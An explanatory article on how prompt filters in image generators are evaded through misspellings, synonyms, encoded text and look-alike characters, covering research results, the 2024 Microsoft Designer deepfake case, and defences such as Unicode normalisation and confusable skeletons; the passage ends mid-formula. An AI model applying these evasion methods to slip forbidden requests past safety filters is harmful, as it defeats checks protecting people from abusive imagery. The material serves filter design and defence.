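# Robustness of Prompt Filters in Image Generators to Altered Spelling, Wording and Encoding

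## How a prompt becomes an image and where it can be checked

A text-to-image generator is a model that draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People make 4 billion images a week with one company's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Most image generation services forbid some kinds of picture, and many of them check the prompt with an input filter before drawing anything. The simplest input filter is a blocklist, a fixed list of forbidden words or phrases. Others use a trained classifier or a language model.

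To get past an input filter, a user can misspell a forbidden word, describe the thing without naming it, encode the text, or swap in characters that look the same to a reader but have different computer codes. The filter may then accept a prompt from which the generator still draws the forbidden picture. Researchers disagree about whether to improve the text filter, use a filter that works on the generator's internal version of the prompt, or check the image instead.

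### What services block, and who asks for it

Lists of forbidden content overlap but are not identical. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses seven categories: pornography, violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activities. The policy in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also covers medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds extremism, political content and compromising pictures of real people.

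Research tests cover a narrower range of harms. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors on five generators, but all eight of its collections of unsafe prompts concern nudity or violence. Good results on these prompts are weak evidence that a detector would catch political forgeries, where the harm depends on who appears in the picture.

People who submit forbidden prompts also differ in how hard they try to get past a filter. Some are careless, and Qi and colleagues point out that clumsy wording can make a request unsafe without any bad intent. Others rephrase a refused prompt by hand, using a euphemism or a changed spelling. A few use software that repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish programs that exploit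 the generator's internal parameters from programs that have access only to its outputs. An adversarial prompt is one written by a person or optimised by a program to pass a filter and still produce forbidden content. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs prompts against it. A filter can stop nearly all careless users but very few adaptive attackers, so a detection rate means little without knowing which kinds of users the test prompts represent.

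### From text to tokens

A user might give the prompt "a red tulip in the rain" to a generator such as Stable Diffusion, the openly released model on which researchers have done most of this work. The model's networks operate on numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would fail on every word outside it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) solved this problem for translation programs in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* by adapting byte pair encoding, a data compression method.

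The method starts from single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins them into a new symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new symbol for each join. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with a text containing only the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The method joins "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", and, at the ends of words, "e" with "r". The tokeniser can then represent "lower", which does not occur in the text, as "low" plus "er".

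Common words therefore become one token, rare words become several, and a string that resembles nothing in the training text is split into single characters. In the original method, the tokeniser could still fail on a character absent from the training text. Many later tokenisers avoid this by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit computers use to store text.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the tokeniser and text encoder of CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The tokeniser converts capitals to lower case. With its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, it might well keep "tulip" as one token but split the misspelling "tullip" into "tul" and "lip". A blocklist containing only "tulip" would not match the misspelling, but the text encoder would still receive two usable pieces.

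### From tokens to embeddings

The text encoder is a network that turns tokens into the numbers used to guide image generation. It gives each token a list of numbers, called an embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers in which tokens affect one another, so that the numbers for "tulip" reflect the "red" before it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the result is a table of 77 rows, one for each position in the prompt, with 768 numbers in each row.

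The encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and that marker's row matters more than the rest. In CLIP, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so the end marker is the first position that can draw on the whole prompt. Radford and colleagues use its numbers as the embedding of the full text. Qi and colleagues measured how strongly each token drew on the others in one harmless and one adversarial set of prompts, and the end marker did so most strongly in every prompt. This result is unsurprising given CLIP's design, but it explains why several filters use only this row.

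To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "tulip" as (3, 4), "daffodil" as (4, 3) and "lorry" as (4, −3). Each has length 5. Tulip and daffodil have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and tulip and lorry have (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

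Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying texts and trained CLIP on them in batches of N pairs. Each training step raised the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. As a result, texts that go with similar pictures tend to get similar embeddings, even if they have no words in common.

Newer generators have larger text encoders. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) traces the change from CLIP to T5, a bigger text network, and then to full language models. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a language model to handle long and complex prompts in English and Chinese. *Lens* (2026) puts another language model in front of the generator to rewrite vague requests as detailed prompts. A service with that design has two texts to check, since the rewritten prompt may be unacceptable even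 if the filter accepted the user's version. Much of the evidence on filters comes from older designs. Qi and colleagues, for example, ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though they repeated some on Flux.1, which uses T5 alongside CLIP.

### From noise to picture

During training, developers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to predict it. To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats the process many times. In Stable Diffusion, all of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder turns into a visible image at the end.

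The embeddings guide every step. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + g × (with − without)

Qi and colleagues give 7.5 as the typical value of g. If the network predicts 0.20 for a number in the latent without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. A small effect of the words "red tulip" on one prediction becomes a large effect on the picture over many steps. The generator Z-Image takes 50 steps in its base version and 8 in its fast one, according to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026).

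### Four places for a check

A service can intervene at four points as a prompt becomes an image: the raw text, the embeddings, the image as it forms and the finished image.

A check on the raw text covers every character the user typed, including unusual ones, and can block a prompt before the generator runs. Searching for blocklisted terms takes almost no time, but the check takes longer if a language model reasons about the request. A check at this stage has no information about how the generator will respond to those characters.

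A check on the embeddings uses the same numbers that guide the drawing. The text encoder has to run anyway, so the check adds little time. Qi and colleagues list 64.98 seconds per image without their check and 65.02 seconds with it. Their running text gives the second figure as 69.02, probably a slip, since the check is a three-layer network that processes a single row of 768 numbers. The drawback is that the check depends on one encoder, so Qi and colleagues had to retrain it for T5. The embeddings also don't fully determine what will appear, because the same prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise.

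An in-generation check examines the generator's internal state while the image is forming. The picture is still full of noise at that stage, and *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers made for finished images do little better than chance on it. Decoding the latent into an image for inspection also takes time, but *FlowGuard* uses a simplified decoder that cuts this from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. Other in-generation checks work directly on the generator's internal values, without decoding.

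*InGuard* (2026) describes a system that saves time by stopping generation once an image's latent looks risky. Li and colleagues found that a full image took between 2.4 and 62 seconds on one graphics card, depending on the generator, and that stopping after step 15 of 50 saved 61 to 72 per cent of that time. The saving applies only to blocked prompts, since an accepted image still needs all its steps, and it is smaller for a generator that takes only 8 steps.

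An output check inspects the finished image the user would receive, however the prompt was spelt. On its own, it has no access to the prompt. It also runs only after all the computation needed to generate the image has been done, but generation has become much faster for some systems. The base version of Z-Image took 62 seconds in the test by Li and colleagues, whereas the fast version needs less than one second on a data-centre chip, according to *Z-Image* (2025). OpenAI's fastest setting takes as little as six seconds.

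Large services check at more than one of these points. OpenAI runs language-model checks on each request before it reaches the image generator. A separate safety model then examines all input text and images, as well as the finished picture before the user gets it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all these checks compute a score for the prompt or the image, and the service blocks anything whose score reaches a threshold. A blocklist is the extreme case, with a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

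Filters score prompts on different scales. *Not Safe for All* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.5 for one text classifier and 9.0131 for Latent Guard, a filter that compares a prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts. OpenAI's moderation service computes a separate score for each category of harm. Qi and colleagues reverse the scale, counting prompts that score above 0.5 as safe. Because raw scores can't be meaningfully compared across filters, researchers compare error rates.

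The detection rate is the share of unsafe prompts that a check catches, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. Many papers call these the true positive, false negative and false positive rates, respectively. "Attack success rate" is a less reliable label. For filters, Qi and colleagues count every unsafe prompt that gets through as a success, even if the generator draws nothing unsafe.

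Suppose that a service forbids pictures of tulips and that its filter gives ten invented prompts these scores:

| Prompt | Wants a tulip? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a red tulip in the rain | yes | 0.97 |
| a field of tulips at dawn | yes | 0.92 |
| a tulip chair in a waiting room | no | 0.83 |
| a tullip on a windowsill | yes | 0.71 |
| a rose in a vase | no | 0.52 |
| the flower of the Dutch bulb craze | yes | 0.44 |
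| a Dutch windmill | no | 0.36 |
| a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem | yes | 0.31 |
| a bicycle against a wall | no | 0.08 |
| a grey cat asleep | no | 0.03 |

Five prompts ask for a tulip and five do not (a tulip chair is a piece of furniture). The choice of threshold decides which errors the service makes:

| Threshold | Detection rate | Miss rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
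| 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the chair scores higher than the misspelt flower. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a service needs a better scoring method to reduce both. If each of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images came from one harmless prompt, even a 1 per cent false-refusal rate would mean about 40 million refusals a week.

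Li and colleagues set their threshold using only harmless prompts. They score 200 of them and block a new prompt if no more than 14 score as high as it does. This keeps the expected false-refusal rate at or below 7.5 per cent, provided that later harmless prompts resemble the 200, but it does not limit the miss rate. To compare their check with six others, they instead set every detector's threshold to block at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, or 5 per cent, and then compared detection rates, so that no detector could gain an advantage just by blocking more prompts.

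## Why a filter and a generator can read the same prompt differently

A user who changes "tulip" to "tullip" gains something only if the change affects the filter more than the generator. Let p be a prompt that the filter blocks, such as "a red tulip in the rain", and let p′ be an altered version of it. Write f for the filter's score and t for its threshold. The filter has failed if all of these conditions hold:

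- f(p) ≥ t, so the filter blocks the original;
- f(p′) < t, so it accepts the altered version;
- the generator draws from p′ nearly what it would have drawn from p.

The last condition takes some work to test, because a generator draws a different picture from each starting noise. A researcher can give both prompts the same starting noise and compare the two pictures, or generate many pictures from each prompt and count how many contain a tulip. Suppose that 90 of 100 pictures from p contain a tulip. If 85 of 100 from p′ do too, the altered prompt works almost as well as the original. If only 3 do, the filter's decision still counts as an error, but the service has drawn hardly any forbidden pictures. Qi and colleagues don't include this condition in their attack success rates, so the rates may overstate the damage.

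### What has to differ

A filter can compute its score only from the embedding E(p) that also guides the generator, so that f(p) = h(E(p)) for some function h. If p and p′ have the same embedding, they then get the same score, and the failure cannot occur. If their embeddings are merely close, it can occur only where h changes sharply between them. A filter that works from the raw characters, or from another network's embeddings, lacks this protection, because two prompts that are almost the same for the generator can be far apart for that filter.

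A filter and a generator can read the same prompt differently partly because they are trained on different data. CLIP's training on pictures puts an indirect description of a tulip near the word "tulip". A moderation classifier usually learns from sentences that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so it will treat the description like the word only if those sentences included something similar.

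The two systems may also have different vocabularies. The generator's tokeniser might split "tullip" into "tul" and "lip", while the filter's might split it into "t", "ull" and "ip". *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) points out that typos can change how a model splits and represents an otherwise familiar word. These changes may differ between two models.

Capacity also affects how well each model reads altered text. A filter runs on every prompt, so services have a reason to keep it small and fast, even if the generator's text encoder is large. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which common neural networks did much worse on misspelt text, although training on noisy text made the drop smaller. Among the large language models tested, GPT-4 was the most robust and came close to human readers.

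### Five changes to the word "tulip"

The table below takes the blocked word through five changes. The token splits are schematic and come from no particular tokeniser.

| Change | What the user types | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | tulip | tulip |
| Misspelling | tullip | tul + lip |
| Description | a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem | mostly one token per word |
| Another language | Tulpe (German) | tul + pe |
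| Encoding | uvmjq (each letter moved on by one) | u + v + m + j + q |
| Look-alike character | tuliр (the last letter is Cyrillic) | tuli + two single bytes |

A blocklist containing only "tulip" misses all five altered versions, because it compares character codes and none of these strings contains the five codes in order. The list's owner can add variants, but dropping, adding, replacing or swapping one letter of "tulip" gives 285 different strings even with only plain lower-case letters, and 233 of them do not contain the word itself. Two such changes give tens of thousands. Searching inside longer words helps a little. It catches "tulips" and happens to catch the French "tulipe" and the Spanish "tulipán", but it misses the German "Tulpe" and the Chinese "郁金香".

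**Misspelling.** A trained classifier receives "tullip" as the fragments "tul" and "lip". If its training text contained few errors, these may be of little use, and it may even associate "lip" with faces. The generator's text encoder receives similar fragments, but it has probably processed many misspelt captions, and other words in the prompt, such as "vase" or "garden", also suggest a flower. Some misspellings still affect the pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used a program to find the character changes that moved a prompt's embedding furthest, and tested them on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP encoders. Even one such change made the pictures match the original caption less well. These were worst cases, so an ordinary typo should have less effect.

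A prompt can describe a tulip without naming it, as in "a cup-shaped spring flower on one stem". Every word is common and correctly spelt, so the classifier can process the tokens easily, but no single word is forbidden, so it has to infer the subject from the whole phrase. A generator has to do roughly the same to draw anything, and it may still draw the wrong flower, since a crocus also fits the description. A vague description therefore lowers both the chance that the prompt is blocked and the chance that the image shows a tulip.

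A classifier trained on English has little basis for scoring "Tulpe", the German word for tulip, and even less for the Chinese "郁金香". Many recent generators are designed to handle both English and Chinese. *Z-Image* describes a text encoder chosen partly for its proficiency in the two languages, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training captions in several. If the filter in front of such a generator handles only English, someone who writes in Chinese will get past it without trying to.

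**Encoding.** A classifier doesn't recognize "uvmjq" as "tulip" with each letter shifted forward by one, though it may score the string as suspicious because it is so odd. A generator that relies on CLIP doesn't recognize it either, because hardly any picture of a tulip has "uvmjq" in its caption. The generator will draw something else, so the filter's error does no harm.

This changes if a language model rewrites the prompt before the generator draws the image. Qwen-Image-2.0 has such a rewriter, built on a 9-billion-parameter language model. Its developers stripped detailed picture descriptions down to short, colloquial requests and trained the model to reconstruct the full versions. They report no tests on encoded text, but a capable language model could well decode a shifted alphabet. The rewritten prompt would then contain the plain word "tulip", and the filter's error would cause harm.

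**Look-alike character.** The Latin letter "p" and the Cyrillic letter "р" look the same in most fonts, but Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, gives them different codes, 0070 and 0440. The usual text encoding stores the first as one byte and the second as two. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the "p" in "tulip", the filter and the generator both receive "tuli" followed by an unusual character, and the generator may not handle it any better than the filter. Researchers have tested this change more closely than the others.

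### What one foreign letter does to a picture

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with homoglyphs, or look-alike characters. They began with letters in unimportant words. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the "o" in "of" with one from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script changed the women's features, clothing and jewellery.

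To measure the effect, they wrote 30 short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, and generated pictures with and without a foreign letter. They then used a separate CLIP model to compare each picture with a text that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". If sᵢ is the cosine similarity for prompt i without the letter and s′ᵢ the similarity with it, then over N prompts:

relative bias = (1/N) × Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) / sᵢ

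A rise in similarity from 0.20 to 0.24 is a relative bias of 20 per cent. In Stable Diffusion, the Greek letter mostly affected images of buildings, while the Korean letter and one used in African languages strongly affected images of people. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect. The results for DALL-E 2 were similar but noisier, because its users could not fix the starting noise.

Two further tests traced the effect to the text encoder. In the first, the researchers subtracted the embedding of a Latin letter from that of a Korean one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards Korean culture although the text had not changed. The second tested statistically whether characters from a script lie closer to words for the matching culture. CLIP showed a significant association for all five scripts tested, with effect sizes between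 1.07 and 1.86 standard deviations, while a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed none.

These alterations would not have bypassed a blocklist containing "actress", because the researchers had left that word unchanged. A user who wants to get past a blocklist has to alter the forbidden word itself, and DALL-E 2 mostly failed to draw what the altered words named. With a Cyrillic "B" in "Big Ben in the rain", it drew rainy places without the tower. Struppek and colleagues report that they could make any object disappear in this way, although names of several words needed a foreign letter in each word. A prompt with a look-alike character in "tulip" would probably have passed the filter, but DALL-E 2 would not have drawn the flower. The first experiments point to a different weakness, since a picture can contain an ethnic stereotype even when the prompt mentions no ethnic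 group for a text filter to match.

The remedy they tested is called homoglyph unlearning. It starts with two copies of the text encoder. The original, E, stays fixed, and training adjusts the copy, E′, to minimise

loss = − mean cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ mean cos(E(z), E′(z with h))

where z is an ordinary English prompt, h is a foreign look-alike for one of its letters, and the sum runs over all the look-alikes. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts where they were. The second gives a prompt with a foreign letter the embedding that it would have had with the Latin one. The researchers ran 500 training steps, each with 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each of five foreign versions of the letter "o". Almost all of the cultural bias disappeared. Picture quality hardly changed: FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures on which lower is better,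 went from 17.05 to 17.22.

The remedy could make input filters easier to evade, though the study did not test this. An encoder trained in this way on look-alikes for "p" would give "tuliр" the embedding of "tulip", and the generator would draw the flower, but a blocklist containing "tulip" would still find no match. The filter's harmless error would become a real failure unless the service converted look-alikes to standard letters before checking the text, a form of normalisation. The more robust encoders in *Robustness in Both Domains* raise the same problem for misspellings. They kept SDXL's images closer to the original caption after a character change, which helps people who mistype but also increases the number of spellings a filter must recognise.

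### Why recent generators can use damaged words

The difference comes partly from the text these systems learned from. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on captions from the internet, where people misspell words, mix languages and paste in odd characters. Struppek and colleagues consider it almost certain that such collections contain non-Latin letters unless rigorously filtered. They also suggest that a large encoder can learn what a script implies from relatively few examples.

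Captions for newer generators are cleaner. A captioning model wrote Z-Image's in a plain, factual style. The developers also added simulated user prompts, most of them deliberately incomplete, but these train the generator to draw from short requests, not misspelled ones. If Z-Image can draw a tulip from the prompt "tullip", the ability probably comes from its text encoder, which the developers took ready-made and left unchanged during training.

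That encoder is Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The related generator in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures. Its developers say they chose this model because it had already learned to relate language to images, had kept nearly all of its language ability, and could take a picture as input for editing tasks. The generator uses the numbers from the model's last layer as its version of the prompt. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses the model's successor, Qwen3-VL, again unchanged.

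None of these reports tests altered spellings, but experiments on similar language models suggest what their encoders can do. A tokeniser always splits a given word in the same way, although its vocabulary would allow others: "cat" could be one token, or "c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models ordinary text that they had split in unusual ways, and measured how much of their normal performance the models kept on 20 sets of test questions:

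| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The three models ranked in the same order on normally split text, so the stronger models were also more robust. This supports the point about capacity, though three models of similar size are a small sample. Zheng and colleagues also found that models without instruction training gave garbled answers to unusually split text but had often understood it. Only the understanding matters for a text encoder, because it doesn't write answers.

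In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how three models process text that is fed in as single characters. At each layer, they compared the model's internal vector at every character position with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and listed the five closest tokens. They then measured the share of the text's original tokens that appeared in any of these lists. At the best layer, this share was above 95 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, between 56 and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and between 51 and 55 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

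The researchers showed that the models needed these rebuilt words by removing the part of the internal numbers that corresponded to each one. Accuracy fell sharply if they did this from an early layer onwards, and hardly at all if they started late. Preventing the letters of a word from influencing one another in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy. The models apparently assemble "t", "u", "l", "i" and "p" into something like their usual representation of "tulip", then continue as if the word had been typed normally. But the recovery share is a poor guide to robustness across model families. Qwen had the lowest share but lost only 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama lost more than 30.

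Rare words go through a similar process in normal use. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a model receives as "un", "h" and "appiness". The early layers combine information from the first two pieces into the last, and the model then retrieves a representation of the whole word. The researchers found no such representation for 23 per cent of words with several tokens.

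All of these experiments were easier than a real misspelling in one respect, because every letter was correct and in its proper place. They also measured answers to questions rather than pictures, and a generator may fail to draw something that its encoder has represented correctly. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that generators often leave part of the information in their text embeddings unused. A generator with a language-model encoder probably draws a tulip from a larger number of altered spellings than one with CLIP, but the size of the difference is unknown.

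### How a blocklist performs on altered prompts

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built CoPro ("concepts and prompts"), a dataset that keeps the forbidden idea the same while the wording changes. They used it to train and test a filter based on the generator's own encoder. CoPro covers 723 harmful concepts, each a word or short phrase. They used 578 of these for both training and testing, and the other 145 only to test how the filter handled concepts that were not in its training data.

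A language model wrote captions of at most 20 words that had to contain the exact concept. If the concept were "tulip", one caption might be "A tulip leans in a blue vase". The collection has four versions of every caption:

- **Explicit:** the caption as first written, with the forbidden word in it.
- **Safe:** a rewrite by the language model without the harmful content, such as "A candle leans in a blue vase".
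- **Synonym:** the original caption with the forbidden word replaced by one of similar meaning.
- **Adversarial:** the original caption with the forbidden word replaced by a string that a program has optimised to have almost the same effect on CLIP. The program excluded words close in meaning, so that it would not simply find more synonyms.

Each of the four versions has 56,526 captions, for a total of 226,104. Every test mixes one of the three unsafe versions with the safe one in equal numbers, so a filter that guessed at random would be right half the time.

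One of the filters in the comparison was a plain blocklist, which searched each prompt for the concepts under test. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Unsafe version | 578 known concepts | 145 held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Synonym | 0.549 | 0.482 |
| Adversarial | 0.587 | 0.494 |

The distinction between known and held-out concepts doesn't matter for a blocklist, because a blocklist does not learn and this one contained every concept in both columns. On altered prompts, it did little better than chance for the known concepts and slightly worse for the held-out ones. Its few correct blocks on synonyms were partly luck, because the language model sometimes chose a synonym that was itself on the list, as Liu and colleagues explain.

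Accuracy mixes two kinds of error, but some arithmetic separates them. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts,

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-refusal rate) / 2

so the detection rate exceeds the false-refusal rate by 2 × accuracy − 1. For known concepts, the difference is 61 percentage points on explicit prompts, 10 on synonyms and 17 on adversarial prompts. The safe prompts were the same each time, and so was the list, which means that the false-refusal rate cannot have changed. The detection rate therefore fell by about 51 points when synonyms replaced the forbidden words and by about 44 when optimised strings did. For the held-out concepts, it fell by about 80 points or more in both cases.

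The same formula shows that the blocklist had trouble even with unaltered prompts. If it caught every explicit prompt, as it should have if the language model had followed its instructions, it also blocked 39 per cent of the safe ones. If it blocked no safe prompts, it caught only 61 per cent of the explicit ones. The published accuracies do not show which is closer to the truth, but the shorter list's better score favours the first explanation, since a list of 578 terms will match harmless text by accident more often than a list of 145.

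A language model with 7 billion parameters, asked to classify each prompt without a blocklist, scored 0.747 on explicit prompts, 0.764 on synonyms and 0.867 on adversarial prompts for the known concepts. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt. It scored lower than the blocklist when the forbidden word was present, but its score did not fall when the word changed. A model with broader training can evidently recognize changes of wording that a blocklist misses.

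CoPro also provides some evidence on whether the generator still draws what the filter misses. Liu and colleagues generated pictures from the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran two image classifiers on them. The classifiers marked 23.2 per cent of the pictures from explicit prompts as unsafe, 22.3 per cent from synonyms and 22.1 per cent from adversarial prompts. The alterations that reduced the blocklist's accuracy to near chance therefore barely changed the share of pictures marked unsafe. All three figures are low, possibly because some harmful concepts are hard to recognise in a picture or because the classifiers do badly on generated images.

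The collection contains no set of ordinary misspellings, look-alike characters, foreign words or encoded text, so its results apply to only one of the five changes to "tulip", along with optimised strings. A language model wrote nearly all of it, and people who want a forbidden picture may phrase their requests differently.

### The Microsoft Designer case

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, Microsoft's free image tool, to make such pictures of celebrities. Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and according to VentureBeat, both had built-in measures against explicit requests. 404 Media reported that users got around these measures by slightly misspelling names and by describing scenes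 without sexual terms.

In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images with its tools. It said its filters for explicit content "were running", that it had found no evidence so far that anyone had bypassed them, and that it had strengthened its text filtering as a precaution. 404 Media then found that the reported methods no longer worked. When VentureBeat asked about the changes, Microsoft said only that it was still investigating the images and had strengthened its safety systems.

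The two accounts are compatible because a filter that accepts a misspelt name has run normally, and its records will show an accepted request with no sign of a bypass. Microsoft's statement would also be true if the images had come from somewhere else. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) noted that no other outlet had confirmed the link to the Telegram group, and its own search found nobody on 4chan claiming responsibility. Microsoft's later changes to the text filter show that it thought the filter could be better, but they don't show that the filter had let these images through.

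A similar disagreement arose with one of Microsoft's own engineers, who had reported a safety problem in DALL-E 3. The company told GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. However, Microsoft acknowledges in general terms, in its undated policy document *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks*, that a prompt may get past the input filter, and says that separate classifiers therefore analyse the model's output.

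## The case for repairing the text filter

Microsoft could strengthen Designer's text filter without touching the generator, which is the main attraction of keeping a separate text filter and improving it.

A text filter can also be very cheap, and it works with any generator. Outsiders can audit a blocklist, because a log can record which term matched a prompt, and anyone who runs the same list on the same prompt gets the same result. Staff can update the list within hours. If they discover that "tullip" gets through, they can add the spelling, run the longer list on a sample of old harmless prompts to count the extra refusals, and deploy it.

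A bare blocklist did little better than chance on CoPro's synonyms, so anyone who favours repairing the text filter has to explain what they would add to the blocklist. Zhang and colleagues sort alterations by whether they change characters, words or sentences. Normalisation and spelling correction can undo many changes to characters. Handling changes to words and sentences requires a model that can interpret the prompt's meaning.

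### Standard forms for characters

Unicode often has more than one way to encode text that a reader would consider the same. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* gives the example of "é", which can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical, but a program that compares their codes won't match them.

Unicode Standard Annex #15 defines four standard forms that remove such differences. One of them, NFD, splits every composite character into its parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. Another, NFC, does the same and then rejoins the parts wherever a single character exists for them. Either form makes the two versions of "é" equal if the program applies the same form to both.

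The compatibility forms, NFKD and NFKC, also replace characters that Unicode lists as variants of others, such as circled letters, the bold letters used in mathematical formulas, and the full-width letters that line up with Chinese characters. NFKC therefore turns "ｔｕｌｉｐ" into "tulip". It doesn't change "tuliр" with a Cyrillic last letter, because the Cyrillic "р" is a separate letter, pronounced like an "r". NFKC also keeps some invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, so a filter has to delete those separately.

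Look-alike characters fall under Unicode Technical Standard #39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023). The consortium publishes a table that gives each confusable character a stand-in, and programs use the table to compute a "skeleton" of a text. The documentation of *simd-normalizer 0.1.0*, a software library, has the formula:

skeleton(text) = NFD(map(NFD(text)))

The program produces a skeleton of a text by splitting composite characters, swapping each confusable character for its stand-in, and splitting the result again. Two texts with the same skeleton look alike. A filter can compute the skeletons of the prompt and of each blocked word, then search the prompt's skeleton for each blocked word's skeleton. Both "tuliр", spelled with a Cyrillic "р", and "tulip" have the skeleton "tulip", so the filter finds a match.

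Skeletons are for comparison only. The documentation of a Perl version on MetaCPAN rules out displaying, storing or transmitting them. The letter "m" shows why, since its stand-in is "rn". "Modern" and "modem" both have the skeleton "rnodern", so a blocklist containing "modem" would stop every request for modern furniture. The blogger paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, describes a team that dropped this one mapping to reduce false matches.

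The two standards can also conflict. NFKC preserves a character's identity, while the skeleton preserves its appearance, and paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, explains the difference with the bold capital "I" used in mathematics. NFKC turns it into an ordinary capital "I", but the look-alike table turns it into a small "l". The table treats the ordinary capital "I" in the same way, so the order of the steps matters:

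- If a filter computes the skeleton first and then converts capitals, "TULIP" becomes "TULlP" and then "tullp", which does not match.
- If it converts capitals first, "TULIP" matches, but "tuIip", with a capital "I" in place of the "l", becomes "tuiip" and gets through.

A careful filter runs both orders and blocks the prompt if either one produces a match.

Replacing look-alike characters can also block harmless words in other scripts. The Russian word for wasp is "оса", and replacing its three Cyrillic letters gives the skeleton "oca", which is also the name of an Andean root vegetable. If a service blocked "oca", it would also refuse Russian prompts that ask for a wasp. The consortium designed skeletons for identifiers such as user names and web domains, where a false match only means that someone has to choose another name, whereas a false match in a prompt filter blocks a legitimate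 request.

The same standard describes a gentler method called mixed-script detection, which flags words that combine letters from different scripts. It would flag "tuliр" and not "оса", but it would also flag Latin brand names with Russian case endings. It doesn't identify the word the user meant, so the service still has to decide what to do with a flagged prompt.

### Spelling correction

Normalisation leaves "tullip" unchanged, because every letter in it is an ordinary Latin one. A spelling corrector looks for dictionary words close to what the user typed. In the classic design, it chooses the word w with the highest value of

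P(w) × P(typed | w)

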